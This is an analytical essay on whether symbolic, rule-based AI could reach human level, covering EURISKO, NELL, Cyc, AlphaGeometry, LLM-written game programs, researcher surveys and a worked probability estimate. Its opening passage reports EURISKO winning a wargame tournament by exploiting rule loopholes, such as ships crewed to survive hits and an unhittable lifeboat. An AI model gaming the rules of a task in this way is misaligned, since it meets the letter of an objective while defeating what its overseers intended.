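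EURISKO also found loopholes. In one simulation a fleet could not lose because nothing could hit its tiny, agile lifeboat, so EURISKO put a similar ship in the final fleet. It also exploited a rule that a hit reduced a ship's crew to the next lower power of ten. It designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough to run the ship.

Lenat entered the fleet in 1981 and won, although nobody connected with the program had ever played the game or seen it played. The organisers then changed the rules to remove the loopholes, but EURISKO won again in 1982 with fast, unarmoured ships. Many of its earlier designs had become illegal or useless, but the "nearly extreme" rule still helped, so EURISKO had learned something more general than a list of tricks.

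Lenat did a lot of the work himself. Each morning he went through the night's results, deleted heuristics he considered invalid and rewarded those he liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit and EURISKO 40%, and said that neither could have won alone. *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that even 40% is probably too generous to EURISKO, because Lenat was promoting his software.

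Nobody ran EURISKO without Lenat's corrections, so his share of the credit is unknown. *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* reports that the code has turned up in public archives, which may let someone try. But the winning design probably didn't come from Lenat's intuition, since he had started the program with a fleet much like everyone else's. The game's designers had also analysed the game by computer, using linear programming, and concluded that about 20 giant ships were best. The tournaments are therefore good evidence that a symbolic program can discover useful rules that people have missed, but much weaker evidence that it can do so without a person to discard its bad ideas.

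### Why the discoveries stalled

EURISKO did less well in other fields. In about 500 hours on mathematics, it considered a thousand new concepts and found 200 interesting ones, including 11 valuable heuristics, but none of these was a powerful new heuristic specific to set theory or number theory. In chip design, it found a compact device that computes two logical functions at once, though only about one plausible candidate in 500 was interesting. It made some real improvements to Lisp programs, but most of its changes to large programs caused errors. Every attempt to let it rewrite its own control program produced bugs.

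Lenat held that a suitable field is one that people have explored little and in which the program can run experiments inside the computer. A fictional space war meets both conditions unusually well. But running experiments only inside the computer also limits what a program can discover. Lenat points out that a program with a simulator of Newtonian mechanics might rediscover Newton's laws but could not discover Einstein's. A program would need to run experiments in the physical world to learn more about it than people already know.

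Lenat and Brown (1984), in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, traced AM's limits to its inability to find powerful new heuristics for the fields it opened up. They also stressed the role of representation and asked where the meaning of a program's discoveries lies. AM's discovery of numbers, which Haase examined closely, illustrates the problem. One heuristic replaced every element of a list with the letter T, which made any two lists of the same length identical. A list of four animals and a list of four towns both became T T T T. Lenat named these rows of Ts "Numbers", so he supplied much of the meaning himself.

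Haase also found that AM could use this heuristic only once, because it recognised only a few fixed kinds of similarity between lists and the rows of Ts gave it nothing more to work on. He concluded that a discovery program will stop at one level unless it produces concepts it can feed back into the same process. EURISKO met this requirement better than AM, but it needed new kinds of slot as it went, about one for every seven heuristics.

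### NELL

A program can also gather knowledge by reading. In January 2010, Tom Mitchell's group at Carnegie Mellon University started NELL, the Never-Ending Language Learner, which read web pages around the clock for years. The group gave it a few hundred categories and relations, such as "city" and "plays for team", and about a dozen examples of each. NELL looked for phrases that tended to appear next to the examples, like "cities such as", and used them to find more examples. It added the new examples with the highest confidence scores to its knowledge base, retrained on the larger collection, and repeated the process.

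NELL also proposed if-then rules. For example, if an athlete plays for a team and the team plays in a league, then the athlete plays in that league. People briefly checked these rules before NELL used them, and approved about nine in ten.

Carlson and colleagues reported in 2010 that NELL had gathered 242,453 beliefs in 67 days and estimated that 74% of them were correct. Accuracy fell from 90% in the first third of the run to 71% in the second and 57% in the last. NELL learned from its own earlier conclusions, so one error could cause others. After it classified Internet cookies as baked goods, for example, it inferred that files were probably baked goods too, because it had found text about people deleting both.

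The group reduced this drift by having people spend a few minutes on corrections every couple of weeks. By 2018 NELL had about 120 million beliefs, with varying degrees of confidence. That was more than Cyc ever had and took far less human work, but most of NELL's early beliefs only placed a name in a category. Writers rarely state the kind of knowledge that Cyc's staff wrote down. Lenat and Marcus note that a web search for whether people believe cats can breathe finds millions of pages on related questions but none on that one, because everybody knows the answer.

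### GPT-3 and Cyc's language

Language models learned much of this unstated knowledge without anyone listing it, so they are an obvious source of rules. In 2023 Lenat and Marcus described an early attempt to use one. They asked GPT-3, a 2020 model, to translate a question into CycL, Cyc's logical language. The question was whether "you" had touched a blue object in the capital of France on 25 September 2022.

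The answer amazed Cyc's staff at first because it had the right general form, but it contained serious errors. The formula said that the date was touching the object, several relations had the wrong names or the wrong number of terms, and nothing stood for "you". Lenat and Marcus still thought it might be close enough to be useful. They proposed that a language model translate the sentences in its training text one at a time, and that Cyc repair each translation and check whether it could already prove or disprove it.

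This early result came from an old model, so it is weak evidence of how well a 2026 model would do. The proposal would make Cyc largely machine-written. It would also need safeguards against NELL's problem, because a false axiom that contradicts nothing in Cyc would pass the check.

### Programs that run without their author

More recent work has mostly used ordinary programming languages. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, produces programs that run without the language models that wrote them. The models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions become the starting points for further changes. EURISKO worked in much the same way, but with a far poorer source of changes. AlphaEvolve wrote a short rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, and the rule recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing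 resources. DeepMind chose the rule over a neural network trained by reinforcement learning because the rule performed better and engineers could read and debug it.

In *Code to Control* (2026), Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues had a small language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, write Python programs that play Atari video games. Another program first turned each frame into a list of objects with their sizes, positions and velocities. The model wrote a program, then repeatedly revised it using a record of how it had played, for up to 20 games.

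In the table-tennis game Pong, an early version of the program moved the paddle towards the ball's current position, and the paddle kept arriving late. The model changed the program to aim for where the ball would be five steps later at its current speed, and halved the distance from the target at which the paddle stopped moving. The score rose from −8 to +18, out of a maximum of 21.

The final Pong program took 7 calls to the model and 25,312 steps of play to produce. Ahmed and colleagues compared their programs with neural networks trained for 20 million steps with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method. The programs scored higher than the networks in three of the six games and lower in the other three, including Pong. They also chose their moves about seven times as fast.

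Language models have overcome one of EURISKO's problems, since all 360 Atari programs in the experiment ran without crashing. But 72% of them scored below the best earlier version in their run. Choosing among versions was easy because the game supplied a score, whereas EURISKO needed Lenat's judgement as well as its simulated battles.

A program can also represent how the world works and let a planner choose the actions. Ahmed and colleagues tested one such system, WorldCoder, in which the language model writes a simulation of the game. It scored −19 at Pong and took about 4,000 times as long to choose a move. Small errors in a simulation add up as the planner looks further ahead, much as they do along a chain of default rules.

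Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning*, gave a much stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, the source code of the simulated worlds where its programs would act. The programs beat standard reinforcement learning on 15 of 16 tasks where the model could also test them. In a grid world where the player must find a key and open a door, the model needed 1,789 steps of experience to write a successful program, while a more advanced learning method needed 400,000.

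Some of these programs contain rules like those in expert systems. In battles from the strategy game *StarCraft*, one type of unit retreats if the nearest enemy of a certain type is within 2.8 map units, or within 5.7 if the unit has just fired. Another type chooses its target by distance, health and shields, so several units independently attack the same enemy.

On other tasks the model worked from recorded data and couldn't test its programs in the simulated world. The table compares the model's average scores with those of the best of six learning methods.

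| Task | Machine-written program | Best learned system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steering a ball through a maze | 176.9 | 62.0 |
| Walking a four-legged robot through a maze | 71.7 | 63.0 |
| Kitchen tasks with a robot arm | 90.2 | 54.4 |
| Following written instructions in a grid world | 99.3% | 65.3% |
| Running and hopping | 59.9 | 80.6 |
| Handling objects with a robot hand | 17.4 | 34.8 |

(Except for the percentages, 0 is the score of random actions and 100 that of an expert.)

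The programs did best on tasks where the main difficulty was finding a route or ordering steps, and worst where it was controlling many joints precisely. The comparison also favours them, because the model had access to the rules of each world, while the learning methods had to work from experience. On the grid-world instructions, its programs succeeded every time, even with no recorded examples. A robot doing physical work such as plumbing would not have a written set of rules like this to work from.

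Results on text games are more even. *AutoHarness* (2026) reports that programs written by Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, beat the much larger GPT-5.2 in 3 of 16 single-player games, lost in 5 and tied in 8. Running the programs cost almost nothing, compared with about $640 for testing GPT-5.2. The comparison leaves out two-player games, because reasoning about an opponent's strategy is much harder to write as code. In Atari games, *Learning Game-Playing Agents with Generative Code Optimization* (2025) found that machine-written programs were competitive with reinforcement learning with 52% to 98% less training time.

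All these experiments depend on an automatic measure of success. The programs also receive their information in a convenient form, such as text, lists of objects or the angles of a robot's joints, so none of them has to recognize objects in a photograph. The experiments are good evidence that machines can write explicit programs that reach or pass human level on narrow tasks, but they provide little evidence about work that is hard to score or that starts with raw images.

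### An army of AI programmers

In a more ambitious version of the idea, a huge number of AI programmers, each better than any human programmer, would write an entire general intelligence as explicit code. This would remove the limits on human labour that held Cyc back. Defenders of the idea expect it to work best where data are scarce, as in the example of Newton's laws and the planets. A robot learning a new job also often has only a few examples to learn from.

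Zhang and colleagues provide a small test of this argument. They gave the model ten recorded runs of a simulated running animal, 1% of the full set. The model's program scored 41.0, while the six learning methods scored between 18.7 and 40.9. With all the recordings, the program scored 42.7 and the best learning method scored 49.1. The program did better against the learning methods when data were scarce, as the argument predicts, although even then one of them almost equalled it.

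However, the program for the 1% case compared the animal's current position and movement with recorded examples, then combined the recorded actions according to how similar the examples were. It was hardly a set of rules, because although a person can read the few lines of code that do this, the skill comes from the stored numbers.

Critics of the idea would expect this. They argue that a general intelligence takes in enormous grids of numbers, such as images and sound, and outputs probabilities, so whatever connects the two will also be an enormous collection of numbers, whether programmers write it or a computer learns it. Ahmed and colleagues found something similar with simulated robots. Their language model wrote formulas for quantities such as posture and forward speed, but a random search had to find the numbers that turned these quantities into forces on the joints. Even then, their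 humanoid robot mostly stayed upright without walking.

Another objection is that the result would be brittle. Programmers might write a convincing chatbot by coding vast amounts of knowledge, but a clever opponent could look for situations they hadn't foreseen. Suppose the programmers write a rule for every known kind of telephone fraud. A swindler with a new story gets past all the rules, but a sensible person may still notice that something is wrong.

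Tests on Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird flies through gaps between pipes, give some evidence of how brittle machine-written programs are. Ahmed and colleagues changed the game's physics after the model had written its programs. The programs still worked when gravity was stronger, air resistance was added or the gaps were narrower. Adjusting a program's numbers without changing its rules completely fixed three of the five cases where a program failed. But no adjustment helped when gravity pulled upward, because the program then needed different rules. Machine-written programs can evidently handle moderate changes, but someone has to rewrite them for larger ones. If a language model must always be available to do this, the system is a hybrid.

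Defenders can reply that vagueness alone doesn't make the project impossible. Classical logic handles vague categories badly, but another formalism might handle them better. Researchers already look inside trained networks to see how they do simple tasks such as addition. If they found that a network added numbers by a clumsy mixture of shortcuts, they might replace the shortcuts with a better method, and with enough labour they might improve a whole network this way. On this view, critics need to say which property of the network would prevent this. Each part might affect too many different tasks for anyone to change it safely, or the parts might involve too many quantities at once for anyone to reason about them. Training another network might also be cheaper.

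Cost seems the most likely obstacle, since developers may abandon even very good rules once a network does better, as Stockfish's developers did. AI systems that write code would make rules much cheaper to produce, but they could also improve network training. Machine-written rules therefore need another advantage, such as speed, low running costs or code that people can inspect. AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule had such advantages, but it is a short function for one well-defined job. It is unclear whether a program large enough for general intelligence would keep them.

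### AlphaGeometry

A hybrid doesn't have to turn everything into rules. For example, Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, which Trinh and colleagues described in *Nature* in January 2024, has a symbolic engine and a language model with separate jobs.

Suppose a triangle has two equal sides, AB and AC, and the task is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal.

1. The engine applies its geometric rules and some algebra until nothing new follows. It hasn't reached the conclusion.
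2. The language model suggests a new point D, halfway between B and C.
3. The engine starts again with the new point. Triangles ABD and ACD have three pairs of equal sides, so they have the same shape and size, and the angles at B and C must be equal.

If a harder problem needs several new points, the program repeats the second and third steps. The engine produces every step of the proof.

The engine also produced the training data. DeepMind generated random diagrams, had the engine deduce everything it could from them, and traced each conclusion back to the facts it depended on. Some proofs used a point that the theorem's statement didn't mention, and the language model learned from these examples which points are useful to add. The process produced about 100 million theorems with proofs, of which about nine million needed additional points. The training data included no human proofs.

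Trinh and colleagues tested the parts of their system on the same thirty olympiad problems that later researchers used. The geometric rules alone solved 7, and adding algebra raised the total to 14. Hand-written advice about which points to add raised it to 18, and the language model raised it to the 25 first announced. In this design, the language model only suggests additions, so it can't solve any problem by itself. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to write complete proofs, it solved none of the problems.

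AlphaGeometry's symbolic engine could solve nearly half of the problems without help, and its network added about ten more. A faster engine with random points later did about as well, so AlphaGeometry is better evidence that the two can work well together than that geometry requires both.

The same division of labour is possible outside mathematics, though with less certainty. In a project with the Cleveland Clinic, statistics suggested links between genetic mutations and diseases, many of them spurious. Cyc then looked for a chain of causes that could explain each link. Lenat and Marcus describe one chain that runs from a mutation through a protein and a series of reactions to early osteoporosis. If the chain was correct, patients would also have slightly raised levels of vitamin D, which researchers could look for in their records. Unlike AlphaGeometry's engine, which can prove a theorem,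 Cyc couldn't prove its explanations, but it could suggest how to test them.

### What this implies for hand-written rules

If a machine-written system or a hybrid reached human level, that would be only weak evidence that the builders of expert systems had been right, because it would be nearly as likely if they had been wrong. Suppose machine-written rules had a 90% chance of succeeding if people could also write such a system by hand, and an 80% chance if they couldn't. Success would then raise the odds that people could do so by a factor of only 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1.

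The figures are invented, but there are good reasons to think the two chances are close. A language model writes quickly and has learned from an enormous amount of text, so its success at writing rules wouldn't show that people can write them fast enough or state what they know. A model that could write rules for nearly all intellectual work would also have to be close to human level itself, so the rules would be the product of a learned system that had reached that level first. A hybrid's success would be even weaker evidence, because its network may be doing the part that people could never write.

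A machine-written system could still show how many rules general intelligence needs. If the number were two million, people could have written that many in 130 to 200 person-years at the rates Cyc's staff achieved, and the hand-written route would look much more plausible than it does now. A requirement of a billion would make it look even less plausible. But even a small number of rules might have been out of reach, because finding a rule can be much harder than writing it down. EURISKO's rule of choosing a nearly extreme design fits in one sentence, but the experienced players who laughed at its fleet had never thought of it.

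## Estimates of the probability

The chance that symbolic AI passes human level depends on the deadline, and people who argue about it often assume different ones. Three versions of the question need separate names.

- *Ever*: a system built by methods like those of expert systems passes human level at some time, if people keep working on it for as long as it takes.
- *First*: such a system passes human level before any other kind of AI does.
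- *In time*: such a system passes human level before learned systems make the matter moot by doing so much intellectual work that nobody has a practical reason to build a rule-based rival.

Let S be the year a symbolic system passes human level, L the year a learned or hybrid system does, and M the year the matter becomes moot. The chance of *ever* is the probability that S comes at all, the chance of *first* is P(S < L), and the chance of *in time* is P(S < M). *Ever* is at least as likely as *first* or *in time*.

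M, the deadline for a symbolic system to reach human level, probably falls some time after L, the date when learned systems do. Customers would need time to trust and afford learned systems, and a hospital might wait for a program whose rules its doctors can read. A symbolic system could then reach human level second and still meet the deadline. But if learned systems drew away all the money and talent before they reached human level, M would come before L.

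### What two surveys measured

For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom sent a questionnaire to 549 people in 2012 and 2013. They defined high-level machine intelligence as a machine able to do most human jobs at least as well as an ordinary person, and asked which research approaches "might contribute the most" to it. Respondents could tick as many of the 17 options as they liked. Of the 170 who replied, 21.3% ticked logic-based systems, compared with 39.6% for artificial neural networks and 47.9% for cognitive science, the most popular choice.

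The 21.3% who chose logic were about 36 people, and the figure isn't a probability. The average respondent chose nearly five options, so someone who chose logic may have expected it to supply only a small part of the machine. Müller and Bostrom call their list an eclectic mix whose particular options are "not of much significance". They asked the question partly to get people thinking about what such a machine would involve before giving dates.

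The sample was also unusual, and the respondents' opinions about methods deserve little weight. Of the 170 respondents, 115 had attended conferences that Müller and Bostrom organised or hosted, including one where Hubert Dreyfus gave a keynote. Only 29 came from a list of the hundred most-cited authors in AI. Six in ten respondents did not tick neural networks, within a year of the ImageNet contest in which a neural network beat every hand-designed rival.

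The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence ran a more recent survey of 475 people for a report on the future of the field (AAAI, 2025). Of the respondents, 67% worked mainly in academia, 19% worked in corporate research and about 20% were students. One question was what minimum percentage of symbolic techniques human-level reasoning would require. Of those who answered it, 61.8% said at least 50%, including the 24.8% who said 75% or more. The other 38.2% said 25% or below.

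Only slightly over 55% of the respondents, about 260 people, chose to answer the questions on reasoning. The 61.8% is therefore about 160 people, a third of the sample. Those who answered were probably more interested in reasoning than their colleagues, since 79% of them called it relevant to their own research.

The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports the survey's other well-known result, that 76% of respondents thought scaling up existing approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people in every area. Scientific American combined the two results, reporting that most members thought neural networks would need "a heavy dose" of symbolic AI to match human intelligence, but the question about percentages covered only reasoning.

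It is also unclear what the percentage measures. Someone could call AlphaGeometry 90% symbolic by counting the steps of its proofs, which its symbolic engine writes, or far less symbolic by counting the numbers stored in each part. Other answers suggest that respondents defined symbolic reasoning loosely. Only 23.7% thought a process had to use a formal system and solver to count as reasoning, and 37.4% thought it had to guarantee correct results. But 76.9% rated combining learning with reasoning as very important. These respondents wanted hybrids, and any of them could consistently have believed that hand-written systems had no chance of passing human level.

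### The survey after 2026

Learned systems have since weakened both AAAI results. FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, and the best score on its top tier was about 5% when that tier appeared in July 2025. In September 2026 the outlet QbitAI reported, in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version. AI agents have also improved quickly at paid work. The *Remote Labor Index* of Mazeika and colleagues measures how often they complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent did so on 2.5% of projects in October 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 did so on 41.3% in November 2026, according to Anthropic's announcement.

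These models learned nearly all their skills from training. They also write and run short programs while they work, and a respondent who had answered "at least 50%" could count those programs as the symbolic half. The prediction would then be correct, but it would not support expert systems, because no specialist supplied the programs.

A better defence of the 76% is that learned systems still haven't reached human level. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* reports that none of the models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. The respondents may also have meant something narrower by "current approaches" than the methods that produced the 2026 models. Even so, the survey is now poor evidence that learned systems will stall and create a need for rule-based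 ones.

### Extrapolating from slow progress

Another way to estimate is to extrapolate from a field's past progress. Robin Hanson, who defended Cyc in 2008, worked as an AI researcher at Lockheed and NASA from 1985 to 1993. In *AI Progress Estimate* (2012), he guessed that his own area, reasoning with probabilities, had covered 5–10% of the distance to human level in twenty years, without noticeable acceleration. At that rate, the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years. He concluded that AI probably had at least a century to go, and perhaps many centuries.

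Over the next five years he asked other experienced researchers the same question. Several of them worked on parts of symbolic AI, and they gave very different answers.

| Researcher | Field | Progress towards human level in about twenty years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Boi Faltings, Henry Kautz | Constraint satisfaction | Already at or past human level at the start |
| Francesca Rossi | Constraint reasoning | 10%, slowing down |
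| Murray Shanahan | Knowledge representation | 10%, no acceleration |
| Melanie Mitchell | Analogical reasoning | 5%, no acceleration |
| Thore Husfeldt | Explanations people can understand | Less than 0.5% |

Faltings's and Kautz's answers are consistent with the record of explicit search, which does best on exactly defined problems. Shanahan's field is the closest to hand-written expert systems, and at the rate he estimated, it would have needed another 180 years from 2012 to reach human level. Husfeldt's answer is consistent with the limits of expert systems' explanations. These systems were supposed to be good at explaining themselves, but MYCIN printed a list of the rules that fired, which is far from the explanation a good teacher would give. Rossi disagreed with Faltings and Kautz about nearly the same field, which suggests that they meant different things by "human level".

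AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* used about fifteen estimates of progress that Hanson had collected to forecast when human-level AI (HLAI) would arrive. The method divides the years worked by the fraction of the way to HLAI covered in that time, then subtracts the years already worked. Hanson's data gave a median of 372 years from 2020. The same method applied to 107 responses from a 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers gave 36 years.

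Experience explains part of this tenfold gap. Hanson asked only people with at least twenty years in their field. In the 2016 survey, the eight people with that much experience gave a median of 142 years, while those with less than ten years' experience gave a median of 24. The method assumes that progress continues at its past average rate, although 67% of the 2016 respondents said it was speeding up. It also assumes that human-level AI arrives when the median subfield reaches human level.

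Mitchell's answer shows how badly extrapolation can fail. At the rate of progress she estimated, human-level analogy was 380 years away in 2012. Within about a decade, a general-purpose language model could solve most of the letter-string puzzles she had used to test her own program. This advance came from a different approach rather than from faster progress with the field's own methods.

Hanson's forecasts of centuries look far too long for AI as a whole, but they may still be reasonable for the older methods, because nothing comparable has happened to the writing of rules by hand. They are relevant to whether symbolic AI could reach human level *first* or *in time*, since both depend on speed. They give almost no information about whether it could *ever* do so, because a field progressing steadily toward human level looks much the same in its early decades as one that will stop at 30%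 of the way.

### A forecast about the first general AI

The most direct figure for *first* comes from Metaculus, a website that combines people's forecasts of events. Barnett, in *Will the first AGI be based on deep learning?*, asked whether the first AGI would rely on training many-layered neural networks. In about October 2024, 267 forecasters gave a median probability of 95% and a mean of 84.8%. The mean is lower because a minority put the chance far below 95%.

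That leaves between 5% and 15% for everything else, which includes expert systems, copies of the human brain in software, learning methods that nobody has invented yet, and perhaps some hybrids. If hand-written rules account for a tenth of that, their chance of being first is 0.5–1.5%, but the tenth is a guess. The forecasters also answered before the advances of 2025 and 2026.

No published estimate gives the probability that hand-written rules could take AI past human level. Müller and Bostrom asked which approaches might contribute, AAAI asked about the proportions in a mixture of approaches, Hanson asked about the speed of progress, and Barnett asked about the main competing approach. A useful survey question would exclude neural networks at run time, specify that people write the rules, and ask separately whether such a system could ever pass human level and whether it would be the first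 to do so. Nobody has asked this, perhaps because most AI researchers would probably find the question strange in 2026.

### Judgements about Cyc

Douglas Lenat estimated that writing down common sense for his project, Cyc, would take twenty years and tens of millions of dollars, with a 10–20% chance of success. He made the estimate after discussing the idea with Marvin Minsky of MIT and Alan Kay of Apple, according to a profile quoted in Afflictor's blog post *It Was Just Barely Doable*. Founders seldom underrate their own projects, so 10–20% is a low figure. Success also meant only that Cyc would have common sense, which is less than passing human level.

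Cyc's record since then should lower the estimate. Suppose the starting estimate is 15%, and a workable project would have had a 90% chance of succeeding by 2023, after nearly forty years. The chance that the project was workable but had not yet succeeded is then 0.15 × 0.1 = 0.015, and the chance that it was unworkable is 0.85. Given that Cyc had not succeeded by 2023, the probability that the approach is workable is 0.015/(0.015 + 0.85), or about 1.7%. If a workable project had only an even chance of succeeding by then, the probability would be about 8%.

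Ernest Davis, who studies commonsense reasoning at New York University, wrote that the AI community regards Cyc as "a very elaborate failure". He adds in *Evaluating CYC* (2016) that this opinion is common even among specialists in knowledge representation, the people most likely to sympathise. Researchers who needed knowledge about the world used Wikipedia or free databases of words, and very few people outside the company used Cyc.

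In 2008, Hanson predicted that serious AI projects would start importing Cyc's knowledge if knowledge mattered as much as Lenat thought. In 2016, such projects were avoiding it.

However, Davis did not consider the matter settled. Newcomers found Cyc hard to use, its team had published very few examples of what it could do, and customers had kept paying for it for thirty years. Since people wrote the axioms, nearly all of them are presumably true, and the main uncertainty is how much of common sense they cover. Nobody outside the company had measured this, and nobody knew how to draw a representative sample for such a test. Some of Cyc's bad reputation may therefore come from ignorance of what it can do, which is a reason to keep the estimate above zero.

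Eliezer Yudkowsky dismissed Cyc altogether in his 2008 exchange with Hanson. Chimpanzees share about 95% of our DNA and much of our brain structure, he wrote. A trainer can teach one to hold up signs reading "Paris", "is capital of" and "France", but can't explain to it that Paris is the capital of France. He thought Cyc was far less sophisticated than a chimpanzee's mind, and so nowhere near understanding such a sentence. Hanson answered that computers already do many things no chimpanzee can learn, so AI needn't acquire a chimpanzee's abilities before it acquires human ones.

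Hanson was right about that, as any chess program shows. But he also wrote that Cyc gave "little cause for optimism for human level AI anytime soon", because it contained only a small fraction of what people know. Though he defended Cyc, he therefore agreed with its harshest critic about the near future, and they disagreed about whether collecting knowledge was a sensible way to begin.

In 2017, while discussing his proposals for aligning learned systems, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano wrote that people could build an entire AI out of learning alone. He called this "the single most likely possibility even though it's not particularly likely". He seems to have given most of the remaining probability to hybrids, since the alternative he described was learning combined with whatever else researchers had found useful, such as search and planning. He found it harder to say what a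 useful technique from logic would look like.

Researchers in 2025 were still arguing about hybrids of neural networks and symbolic AI. Scientific American quotes Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, calling neurosymbolic approaches "incompatible" with how neural networks learn, while Gary Marcus, Lenat's co-author, thought the debate was moving in his favor. Neither was defending a system of hand-written rules without a neural network.

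### A worked estimate

Nobody has published a probability for the hand-written or the machine-written route, so an estimate has to be built from parts. The one here is illustrative. Its inputs are judgements based on how each part of an expert system has performed, and someone who knows the same evidence could choose different ones. The estimate covers success at any time in the future. Each number assumes that the conditions in the rows above it hold.

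| Condition | Hand-written | Machine-written |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The knowledge can be made explicit | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| It can be written at a payable cost | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Reasoning over it stays fast enough | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Perception yields to rules | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| All four | 0.12% | 1.9% |

The top row covers whether the knowledge behind skilled work, apart from perception, can be put into statements at all. MYCIN's specialists were able to do this for meningitis, but everyday subjects such as family life have exceptions that nobody can list. Machines do slightly better on this row because they sometimes find rules that no expert had thought of.

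The two routes differ most in cost. Cyc's staff wrote axioms for decades without finishing, whereas a language model can write code all day for very little money. The 0.8 is below 1 because someone must also check the code.

Cyc needed more than a thousand specialised reasoners and was still often too slow, but engineers could keep adding more, and a machine could add them faster. The estimates are lowest for perception because programmers tried for decades to write rules for seeing and gave up. A machine-written program that could see might be mostly unexplained numbers, which would hardly count as rules.

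By these estimates, the machine-written route has sixteen times the chance of the hand-written one. This ratio is the product of a factor of 4 for cost, 2 for perception, 1.5 for explicitness and about 1.3 for speed. The step from reaching human level to passing it has no separate factor, because engineers could run a human-level program on faster computers and make as many copies as they liked.

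### Changing the inputs

Doubling any one of the four inputs doubles the result, but for the hand-written route that would be only 0.24%. Changing all four together has a much larger effect.

| Inputs | Hand-written | Machine-written |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pessimistic | 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.001% | 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.05% |
| Central | 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.12% | 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 1.9% |
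| Optimistic | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 4.5% | 0.6 × 0.95 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 20% |

According to Scientific American, Google's Knowledge Graph was inspired by Cyc and holds more than 500 billion facts. This shows that large stores of explicit knowledge are affordable. But facts about named people and places are much easier to collect than the knowledge people usually leave unstated, which Cyc's staff wrote down.

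For four equal inputs to give a 10% chance, each would have to be about 0.56. Anyone who gives the hand-written route 10% must therefore think that each obstacle is, on average, more likely than not to be overcome, including the one that computer vision researchers failed to overcome in several decades of work.

Perception is the easiest condition to dispute. Much intellectual work comes as text, so a system might match people at most of it without vision. Removing the perception row raises the estimates to 1.2% and 9.6%. These figures are too high, because the system would still have to understand ordinary language, which was also hard to capture in rules. If a neural network did the reading, the system would be a hybrid rather than purely symbolic.

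### The objection to multiplying stages

Many people distrust this kind of calculation because it tends to produce small numbers whatever the subject. Yudkowsky calls the mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination for president. Silver gave him an even chance at each and put his overall chance at about 2%, but Trump won the nomination the next year.

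One cause of the error is that people estimate the probability of each stage without accounting for success at the earlier ones. A candidate who has passed three stages is evidently stronger than he looked, so his estimated chance of passing the fourth should rise. Another cause is that people are reluctant to assign probabilities as high as 0.99, so their overall estimate falls as they split the same event into more stages. Ten stages at 0.9 each give 35%, and twenty give 12%.

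The first of these errors could easily affect the estimate for symbolic AI. Suppose someone gives the optimistic inputs a 25% chance of being right, the central ones 50% and the pessimistic ones 25%. Averaging the three results gives 1.2% for the hand-written route and 6% for the machine-written one. If they instead averaged each input first and then multiplied, the hand-written route would get only 0.25%.

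The difference arises because success at one stage would be evidence about the later ones. Before the outcome of any stage is known, the averaged probabilities for the hand-written route are 0.24 that the knowledge is explicit, 0.25 that it can be written at an affordable cost, 0.33 for fast reasoning and 0.13 for perception. If the knowledge turned out to be explicit, the optimist would be more likely to be right in general, and the chance of writing it at an affordable cost would rise to 0.35. If that also succeeded, the chance of fast reasoning would rise to 0.52, and success there would raise the chance for perception to 0.27. Multiplying 0.24 by the three corrected probabilities gives 1.2%.

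The objection is a good one, and the central figure for the hand-written route could be ten times too low. But 1.2% is still small, and about 95% of it comes from the optimistic row. It is roughly the probability that the optimists are right about everything, multiplied by the 4.5% chance they would then give.

Lenat's odds provide a rough check with fewer stages. Cyc's long record reduces them to 1.7%, which covers explicitness, cost and most of the reasoning. Multiplying by 0.1 for perception gives 0.17%. Starting instead from 8%, which assumes more patience, gives 0.8%. Both results lie between the central figure and the corrected one. The check isn't fully independent, because it uses the same number for perception as the main estimate.

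The calculation also has no factors for upkeep, learning beyond what people already know, or continued funding, all of which would lower the estimate.

### Racing learned systems

The chances of *first* and *in time* depend on when learned systems pass human level, and in 2026 forecasters moved their estimates of that date much closer. In its November *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The same month, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he expected AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, was more cautious, giving 2040 as his median date for full automation in a debate that Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*.

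Even Erdil's date leaves the hand-written route very little time. At Cyc's rates, a team of 50 would need 130 to 200 years to write 100 million axioms. If the route succeeds, and is equally likely to do so in any of the next 150 years, there is about a 9% chance that success would come before 2040. Its probability of being first is then 9% of 0.12%, or roughly one in 9,000. If learned systems get there by 2030, that probability is about one in 30,000. The probability of *in time* would be hardly any higher, since people would have little reason to keep writing axioms by hand once a machine could do it better.

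In the machine-written route, the model writing the rules would already be close to human level, so the rules could come first only if they overtook that model. If that happened in one in ten of the cases where the route succeeds, the chance of *first* would be about 0.2%.

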